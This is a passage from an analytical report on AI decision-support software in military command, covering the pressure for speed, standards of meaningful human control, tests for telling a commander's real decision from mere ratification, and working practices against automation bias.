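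Two objections apply even to these slow decisions. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, some Chinese writers expect AI to make rapid first strikes more effective. A government that fears such a strike could destroy its forces may decide within minutes whether to go to war, a decision that would otherwise take weeks. This is the best reason to think the argument could apply beyond missile defence, but it depends on forces being vulnerable to a first strike, and a country can reduce that vulnerability by dispersing or protecting them.

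Some of the same writers think war will become too complicated for the human brain, as well as too fast. A commander with three weeks to decide still cannot read six million pages, but a headquarters that has time can handle this volume by assigning more people to check samples of the evidence.

### Speed without a sound aim

Critics reply that acting first is worth little if the action is wrong. Johnson's *Automating the OODA Loop* draws on Boyd, whose loop is also used in the hyperwar argument. Boyd emphasised orientation, the way people make sense of what they observe, and Johnson uses this to stress the role of perception, emotion and rules of thumb in military planning. The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, likewise describes a military decision as more than "a mathematical computation".

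Talbert cites public reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side used decoy artillery and misleading movements to draw the other side's strikes. The deceived side lost about half its force. He admits the details are limited, and it is unclear from his account whether AI chose the targets.

A force that fires one missile at each of 100 targets a day, half of them decoys, hits 50 real targets. If checking cuts that to 60 targets a day but nine in ten are real, the force hits 54 and saves 40 missiles. This argument for checking fails when the enemy's attack will arrive before anyone can check, because a ship's crew gains nothing by saving interceptors if the first missile sinks the ship.

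### Haste set by policy

Some of the pressure comes from a commander's own government. In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its commanders that "speed wins". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the strategy, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An article in Lawfare interprets "alignment" here as alignment between humans and AI.

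Much of the strategy concerns how quickly the department adopts AI rather than how quickly commanders decide. It requires suppliers' newest models to be available within 30 days of their public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed, but it contains no instruction for commanders to skip reviews.

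But quick adoption can affect how well officers check a model's output. Users have to learn each new model's faults, and until they do they can only guess at p. The strategy also calls for measures of "operational cycle-time" in its seven leading projects, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary. One of these projects, Agent Network, covers decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", a range that includes the slowest decisions and some of the fastest.

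Such a measure can lead an officer to skip a check that the checking rule would justify, even though the enemy has not forced him to. Suppose a check is worth 5 and the enemy can do 3 worth of harm during the delay, so the check is justified. If a slow month also harms the officer's career by an amount he counts as another 3, the total harm is 6 and he will skip the check. Talbert similarly writes that speed wins easily if every measure rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation. The strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact", which could count mistakes if the department designs them to. However, a cycle time is known at once, while an inquiry into a bad strike can take months.

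A fast enemy is a good reason for haste in missile defence. Officials would say the policy simply prepares for such an enemy, and INSS also expects decision speed to be decisive. But neither point explains why a campaign plan should come sooner, or why the United States had to choose its first targets in Iran so quickly when it also chose the date of the attack.

### What happens to the time saved

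Software could also give commanders more time to think. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command as saying that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Suppose a staff needs ten hours to prepare a plan and the commander has one hour to consider it. If software cuts the preparation to one hour, the commander can take four hours and the headquarters will still finish in five hours instead of 11. Blue was in this position in the second row of the earlier table, working twice as fast as before and still checking everything.

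It is unclear whether headquarters use the time this way. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan fears that review will become a procedure rather than real reflection, because institutions reward speed and scale. Her article is an opinion piece and does not measure how officers spend their time.

The published results of the DASH-3 and Scarlet Dragon exercises show that software saved time, but not whether officers used that time to question the software's advice, rest or start on the next target. The exercises therefore do not settle whether faster war forces commanders to defer to machines. The number of strikes in Iran suggests that some of the time saved there went into attacking more targets.

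A fair measurement would need to compare headquarters working with and without the software. The 2026 strategy could make that comparison harder to arrange, because it orders a budget review of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

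## How can a real decision be told from ratification?

Israel and the United States say that people approved the strikes their software proposed in Gaza and Iran. Such an approval may be a real decision, or it may be ratification, which leaves in place a choice that the presentation of the options and evidence had already settled. A log of approvals looks the same in both cases. Several standards come close to distinguishing the two, though most were written for autonomous weapons or bank loans rather than a commander's staff work.

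### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantial sense.

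The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential definition of meaningful human control in 2018, with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander would hold fire if families were sheltering in a building. If the software receives reports of the families and still keeps the building at the top of its target list, the system fails this condition. Under the tracing condition, investigators must be able to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that others could rightly hold him responsible.

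That person does not have to be the commander and could be a general at a higher headquarters who set the software's rules with full understanding. The system can then meet both conditions even if the commander only passes on its results. The definition is therefore more useful for establishing that somebody controls a system than for identifying who made a particular decision.

### The Pentagon's directive

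The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012, revised in 2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) writes that the United States chose this approach deliberately, and that the phrase can cover the full range of military AI.

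But the directive covers only weapons. IAPS objects that it omits software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, and blames the omission on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. IAPS wants the Pentagon to extend the directive, name one person as accountable for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets or recommendations, and have people carefully review every such target at every stage. Reviewers would still not see a plan or target that the software had left off the list.

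### The UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The December 2025 working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". An officer who approves a strike in Maven intervenes in this sense, however briefly he looks at it, so decision-support systems generally fall outside the definition.

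According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, clarified two points in September 2026 that bear on such systems. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. Software that could fire without approval might therefore meet the definition even in a headquarters where an officer always approves first. He also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that personnel have identified themselves and a category of targets within which the system picks the objects to attack. This distinction is also useful for decision support, because a commander who approves "rocket launchers in this valley" has chosen a category and left the software to choose the launchers.

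The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it, such as limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also called for measures against automation bias. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged governments to keep this level of detail, along with requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

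The group adopted its final report on 4 September. The report affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentions any of those four qualities, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which is campaigning for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. A commander checking a recommendation would need at least two of the deleted qualities, because he has to know where it came from and why the software made it.

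Governments also read the remaining words narrowly. Turkey put on record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard. Russia told a later meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On that reading, an army could comply by keeping whatever approval procedure it already has.

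In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November the convention's members agreed only to two more years of work, without committing to binding rules. Under the new mandate, experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

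The UN deals with decision-support systems separately and has so far only discussed them. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes an informal exchange in June on military AI, including targeting and decision-making tools, as the first such gathering under UN auspices. In October, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said AI is entering so many military tasks that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

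### Credit scores and token review

Civilian law has gone further on this question. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. It argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

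The judges also wanted to close a loophole. SCHUFA could decline to explain a refusal because the bank had made it, while the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. After a bad strike, a software vendor and a commander could each point to the other in the same way.

Under guidance that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee routinely apply the machine's result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

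EU data-protection law is a useful model because judges and regulators had to establish what the person who formally made a decision could have changed. It does not bind armed forces, since it excludes national security and was never meant to govern American or Israeli targeting.

### Five tests for one decision

These standards, and the ways a choice can narrow before it reaches a commander, suggest five tests. The tests concern what the commander could have done, so a commander who accepts a recommendation after examining it properly can pass all of them.

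To pass the evidence test, a commander must have been able to see what the recommendation relied on and where information was missing. The European guidance requires considering all the relevant data, which nobody can do in a war. But a commander should be able to open the most important reports and see which ground no sensor has covered, and he needs time to do so. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person fails to consult easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which he knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. When operators had no reasonable time to check, as reportedly happened with Lavender, the researchers classify the errors as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias.

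The alternatives test is whether the commander could obtain an unlisted option before the deadline. It follows from the power of whoever controls the agenda. A right to reject the whole list doesn't satisfy the test if rejection leaves the commander with nothing.

The limits test is whether the commander understood the thresholds, planning rules and scoring that others had set beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the UN talks asked governments whether people can exercise control indirectly, before a system selects a target. If they can, part of the decision belongs to whoever set the limits, and the commander needs to know what that person chose.

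The refusal test is whether the commander could say no without penalty to himself or his unit. The effect test is whether a different judgement would have changed the outcome.

Some philosophers would dispute the effect test. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if, unknown to him, something would have made him do it anyway. Likewise, a commander who studies a target and orders an attack may deserve blame for it even if his superiors would have overruled a refusal. But blame is separate from control, and an army that presents his approval as a safeguard is claiming that his refusal would have stopped the attack.

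### The warehouse

Suppose the software recommends at noon that a brigade commander shell a warehouse at 18:00, before enemy trucks arrive to collect the rockets inside. It predicts that the shelling will kill nine civilians. The commander approves the attack at 17:00.

| Test | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | He watched the morning's drone video, noticed that no sensor had covered the north side since the previous day, and sent a drone to look | Pass |
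| Alternatives | He asked for a plan to ambush the trucks, and his staff had a workable one by 15:00 | Pass |
| Limits | He did not know that corps headquarters had set the software to keep guided missiles for another front | Fail |
| Refusal | Approval took one click, while a refusal required a written justification and lowered the brigade's weekly score | Fail |
| Effect | His guns would not have fired without his order, and nobody else was planning to attack the warehouse | Pass |

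The commander turned down the ambush because he expected to lose several soldiers in it. A guided missile would have killed an estimated two civilians instead of nine, and corps headquarters would have released one if he had asked. He didn't ask, because he assumed that the software had listed every weapon within range.

The commander therefore decided to attack the warehouse and against the ambush, but he only ratified the use of shells instead of a missile. Corps headquarters had made that choice weeks earlier, before anyone knew about this warehouse. A score of three passes out of five would not show this. The failed limits test is more informative because an investigator can use it to identify the officer who set the rule, who may have had a good reason for it.

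The failed refusal test is harder to interpret. He may have approved the attack on its merits, but the penalty casts some doubt on every approval in his brigade. An investigator could compare the brigade's refusals with those of another brigade that faced similar targets without the penalty.

Either inquiry would need records of what the commander saw and asked for. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states represented at a 2026 international conference on military AI signed a call to document decisions so that accountability could be traced.

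### Why approval rates mislead

If a headquarters lacks such records, its approval rate cannot replace them, because officers who approve nearly everything may still be thinking about each decision. Suppose the software makes 200 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and two officers each review all 200 and reject six. Both have an approval rate of 97 percent, but the careful officer rejects only wrong recommendations, while the other rejects six at random and catches an average of 6 × 10 / 200 = 0.3 wrong ones.

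| Officer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 4 | 97% |
| Rejects six at random | 0.3 on average | 5.7 on average | 9.7 on average | 97% |
| Never makes a mistake | 10 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The careful and random officers have the same approval rate, and even an officer who never made a mistake would approve 95 per cent of recommendations. Ordering officers to refuse more would not help. If the random officer raised his refusals to 20, he would stop one wrong recommendation on average, along with 19 sound ones.

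In a war, nobody knows which recommendations are wrong, but the organisers of an exercise can plant errors and count how many the officers catch. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues used this method in a 1992 aviation simulator study, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. When pilots faced an engine fire, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Without the comparison group, someone might have blamed the automation for all of the mistakes.

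If organisers planted 20 errors, the careful officer, who catches 60 per cent, would find about 12, and the random officer would find fewer than one. Even five errors would usually be enough to tell them apart, since the careful officer would miss all five only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent for the random officer. Smaller differences take more errors to detect. Organisers would need about 100 errors per officer to distinguish reliably between one who catches 60 per cent and one who catches 40.

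Organisers would also have to keep the planted errors rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. An officer who meets a planted error every few minutes will therefore look more careful than he is at work. Airports already insert occasional false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, and a headquarters could similarly spread planted errors over months of exercises. The errors need to be plausible, such as an outdated label on a building that is now a school. Organisers should also count the sound recommendations that officers reject, because an officer who refused everything would catch every error.

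Showing officers wrong recommendations tests only how they treat what is on the screen. Organisers could also remove a good plan from the list and see whether anyone asks for it, or tighten a planning rule and see whether anyone notices. Either change would imitate what happened to the missile in the warehouse example.

### Would a human staff pass?

A human staff would fail some of these tests too. The commander whose slide described a bridge as "intact" never saw the photographs or heard from the engineer who had doubts. In 1914 the Kaiser's advisers could not give him a workable plan for sending his army east in time.

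This is a good reason to apply the tests to both kinds of staff work before replacing one with the other. Software that kept the photographs one click away would do better on evidence, but it might do worse on limits if nobody in the headquarters could explain its planning rules. Software that fails no more tests than the staff it replaces may still be worth having for its speed, but an army can't say it improves the commander's control without comparing the two.

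A headquarters that ran the tests on every decision, even a fuel delivery, would also be unable to function. It should run them only on decisions that could kill people or can't be reversed, and on a small random sample of the rest.

### Delegation to a reliable system

The other objection is that a commander may reasonably leave a task to a system that does it better than people. Kahn argues that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and that armed forces have never required direct human control of every tool. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilot remains responsible during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier but does not steer. The Navy instructs pilots in its flight manual to stay out of the loop and monitor closely, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

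Kahn is right about the fighter, and the tests should not count that launch as ratification. Launches are much alike, the Navy has made a great many, and everyone sees within seconds whether the aircraft is flying. But a commander choosing between two campaign plans has no comparable record of the software's reliability and will never learn how the rejected plan would have turned out.

When there is good evidence that a system is reliable, the decision to examine is the commander's decision to delegate to it. Suppose an air defence commander switches her system to automatic fire for six hours over a sector that friendly aircraft have been told to avoid. She has read its test results for similar conditions and knows what it will treat as a missile. She could have chosen a smaller sector or left the system on manual, and she can switch it off at any time. She doesn't approve any of the individual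 shots, but her decision to delegate passes all five tests.

A headquarters that approves 50 targets a day without reviewing them has also delegated the choice to its software, but nobody there decided to delegate it, examined the software's record or set a limit on how long the arrangement would last.

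## Which working practices keep the decision with the commander?

A headquarters can change how its people work with the software to avoid delegating decisions to it by accident. Researchers have tested several such changes, though mostly on civilians doing short tasks, and nobody appears to have studied one over months of work in a headquarters.

### Writing an estimate first

In an estimate-first procedure, the commander and a few officers each write down their own assessment before they look at the software's. One page is enough to cover the most likely enemy action, two ways to carry out the mission, and a fact that would change the writer's mind. Writing it takes perhaps half an hour. The US Army's planning handbook already calls for a parallel analysis by the commander.

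A war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 shows what the procedure is meant to prevent. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a team that asked Donovan, an AI planning assistant, for a solution as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players saw the flaw half an hour into the game, but one still deferred to Donovan because "the machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

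*First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among consumers. AI summaries of product reviews swayed people most when they read the summary before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion at all. Sticking to their opinion protects them from a bad summary but also keeps them from benefiting from a good one, as seems to have happened with some of the West Point cadets.

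Writing first could also help reduce errors of omission. In a small study, ten British breast-screening readers found 71 per cent of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when working with an AI that had missed them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats this as only an early signal, because the test contained far more AI errors than normal work would.

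A stricter procedure is to write the options without any software. Three captains from the 101st Airborne Division described one such procedure for Modern War Institute after an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their brigade used AI to extract tasks from orders, format documents and suggest awkward questions, but the commander and two of his officers worked out the courses of action by hand at a map. The plans officer then talked through one plan for 20 minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The brigade produced three orders in about 23 hours each, so writing the options by hand did not make the orders late. However, the captains were judging their own staff's work and had no other brigade to compare it with.

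### Forced checks

Software can also make users do something before they accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

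| Help given | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right answers on all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Suggestion after a forced check | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forced checks more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI did even better. The three kinds of check did not differ significantly in their effect.

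The nearly equal scores on all meals suggest that the checks made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, and the figures imply that people answered about 67 per cent of those correctly with a check and 72 per cent without one. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong only one time in 20, forced checks would lower overall accuracy from about 69 to 65 per cent. This rough calculation suggests saving forced checks for decisions where following bad advice is much worse than rejecting good advice, such as whether to bomb a building.

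A 30-second wait hardly matters in a day of planning, but it would take up a sixth of a three-minute decision. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, an American officer told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that his headquarters had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to dislike the designs that protected them best, and that those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Officers who dislike a check may learn to click through it. A better check would ask for something they can find only in the evidence, such as the date of the latest image of a target. In Minab, answering that question might have led an officer to the satellite image of the school. No one appears to have published a test of such checks with officers.

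### Explanations and confidence figures

Explanations are a common remedy for opaque software, but they helped little in the meal experiment. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that written reasoning from an AI made people more likely to follow its mistakes, while highlighting the relevant passage had no notable effect. This suggests that linking to the evidence is safer than having the AI argue for its conclusion.

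Sánchez cautions that many explanations are approximations that software computes after making a prediction. They don't reproduce the model's own calculation, and a tiny change in the input can alter them. A planner might therefore read a convincing reason for choosing a route, even though that reason has little to do with why the software ranked the route first. The Israeli experiment was more favourable to explanations, but it did not show that they helped personnel reject bad recommendations.

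Confidence figures have a similar weakness. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants who also saw a figure whenever the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. According to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, cadets were more likely than the public to look at such indicators.

That habit is useful only if the figures are accurate. A headquarters can check them by counting how many of 100 outputs marked "90 per cent confident" proved right. If only 70 did, the figure will mislead even a careful officer. This check works for vehicle detections, but a headquarters will rarely have 100 forecasts of an enemy general's intentions to count.

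### Training in known failures

Training could teach officers where a particular system fails, for example that its detector misses vehicles in snow. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to break models in training before using them for real plans. The Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* recommends war games in officer education as a stress test. The Command and General Staff College already trains officers with an AI agent, and the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that the agent uncovered blind spots in the officers' plans. This is the Army's own favourable account, and it doesn't cover the agent's blind spots.

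Medical evidence suggests that general courses aren't enough. In a trial described by Sánchez, 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Researchers gave some of them advice containing serious errors, and this group still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The training also covered general knowledge of AI, not practice with one system's known faults.

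Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In an experiment with 27 radiologists, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced from 80 to 20 per cent and that of the most experienced from 82 to 46 per cent.

CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an exam and that units using decision-support systems be certified regularly. Regular certification makes sense because software changes, but a four-hour course for 30 officers after each monthly update would take 120 officer-hours a month.

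### Working without the system

A headquarters can lose its software to jamming, a cyberattack or a contract dispute. Exercises with the software switched off show whether the staff can still plan. They also preserve commanders' ability to make their own estimates, which they need in an estimate-first procedure to compare with the software's.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while reducing the automation. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Staff work is more like those mental tasks than like hand-flying. The study was small and did not measure the same pilots before they relied on automation.

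Medical researchers have compared doctors' unaided work before and after a period of using AI. The studies below measured how often doctors found bowel growths during examinations without AI. The Polish study counted adenomas, which can turn cancerous, and the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Found a growth before using AI | Found a growth after using AI |
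|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

A change in patients over those months could have caused some of the Polish fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Norwegian trial, found no significant change in either group after the AI was removed. The doctors may still have lost skill, because the margin of error for the experienced group allows a fall to about 23 per cent. The AI had not improved that group's results, so they may never have relied on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better when working without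 it. Skill loss is therefore possible but not inevitable.

Military evidence is still at an early stage. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) reports on a yearlong study that uses virtual reality to compare people's observation and recall with and without navigation aids. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) describes a renewed emphasis on basic soldiering skills in case GPS and radio fail. Neither article is about planning staffs. The Army Research Laboratory tried out COA-GPT at Fort Irwin in July 2026 but left the question of which mental skills planners will need for future work, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (DVIDS).

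Michael Hay, an Army psychologist, argues for the Modern War Institute that the Army should study automation bias at its combat training centres, because nobody knows how it will appear in units under the stress of combat. For example, researchers could compare a sleep-deprived unit with a rested one.

A 20-person targeting cell that has replaced a much larger one could not do all the work by hand, however well it trained. It should therefore rehearse a smaller task by hand, such as choosing the ten most important targets.

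### Logs of options, overrides and errors

A log can reveal a fault that no single user could see, though it won't improve today's decision. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. Researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the program had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have calculated either figure.

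A headquarters could record the options its software drops and the rule that removes each one, the recommendations officers override, and the errors found later. If a 48-hour limit removed 60 of 200 plans in a month, the commander would have good reason to question the limit. Storing these records costs little, but somebody has to read them, and twenty entries a week at 15 minutes each would take five hours.

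Officers should give reasons for accepting important recommendations as well as for rejecting them. Hay points out that a commander who follows his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can say he used the most advanced tool available. Requiring officers to log reasons only for rejections would strengthen this incentive to follow the AI. Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors override AI and testing how they perform without it, but presents both as ideas that still need evaluation.

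### Written rules and evidence of use

The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) requires a "robust review process" for these tools because they can fabricate information. In August, the U.S. Army (2025) told owners of AI systems to capture and store prompts and AI-generated content as potential official records. Such records would preserve what an officer asked and saw, but not necessarily a plan that the software filtered out before responding.

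In November 2024, Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, a directive that provides for Responsible AI Senior Officers in the ministry's main organisations. NATO allies adopted principles in 2021 that include making military AI traceable and governable. CSET proposes placing responsible-AI officers inside military units to record system flaws and user mistakes and report incidents, much as safety officers do with accidents.

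At a conference in May 2026, Major General Denise McPhail said that the Army "can't be over-reliant" on AI, according to EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026). Her warning is advice rather than a procedure that an inspector could check.

The Fort Polk brigade provides some of the best public evidence of how AI is used. Its section chiefs checked the AI's drafts and found wrong unit names, map lines in the wrong order, invented control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. They could report only the errors they caught. The captains recommend rehearsing without the tools and naming an officer to validate each type of document. They think adopting AI without these controls leaves a brigade worse off than not adopting it.

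### Six hours to choose a plan

Suppose a brigade receives an order at 06:00 to take a bridge and must choose a plan by noon. It has time for an estimate-first procedure and one forced check.

| Start | Practice | People and time | Delay | Error it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The commander and three officers write their estimates before opening the software's list | Four people for 30 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | A good plan missing from the list |
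| 08:00 | Two officers trace the recommended plan's three most important facts to the original reports | Two people for an hour | None, if the others keep war-gaming | A fact that is wrong or out of date |

At 06:30 the commander opens the list and notices that his idea, cutting the defenders' supply road, is missing. The software dropped it because it would take 60 hours and a planning rule limits plans to 48. The brigade has three days, so he waives the rule and the staff starts work on the plan. At 08:20 the two officers find that the latest photograph of the bridge is two days old. They send a drone, which shows at 09:30 that a span has collapsed.

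The staff still has two and a half hours to adjust. If the check had started at 11:30, the drone would have arrived after the deadline. The written estimates would not have exposed the damage, because the commander also believed the bridge was intact. Tracing the facts in the recommended plan would not have revealed the missing option either.

### The failures that remain

These practices do little to help when the staff is too small, the government rewards speed or nobody in the brigade knows about a rule. A false operational picture that everyone shares is the hardest failure to catch.

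Suppose the enemy has placed dummy guns beside the supply road, and reports from a drone, a satellite and a villager all describe them as real. The commander avoids the road in his estimate, and so does the software. The two officers trace the guns to the three reports, which are all genuine. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the brigade still gives up its best plan because of the dummy guns.

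A calculation shows how much of the remaining risk comes from the picture. Suppose it misleads everyone in 10 per cent of cases. In the others, the commander and the software each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that both are wrong is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.109.

They agree in about 84 per cent of cases, and when they agree they have a 13 per cent chance of being wrong (0.109 / 0.838). That is better than the 19 per cent for the software alone, but more than nine in ten of the shared errors come from the false picture.

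People and an AI system can also overlook the same issue without an enemy causing it. In another War College exercise in July 2025, students wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack and left out Taiwan. Donovan's output also omitted Taiwan, because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. The lead facilitator noticed the omission because he remembered earlier classes discussing Taiwan when it was in the news more often.

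A red team or a second model can help in the same way only if it has information the others don't. For the dummy guns, getting that information would probably mean sending a patrol close enough to see whether they are fake. The patrol might not return before noon, and if the guns are real, its members could be killed or captured.
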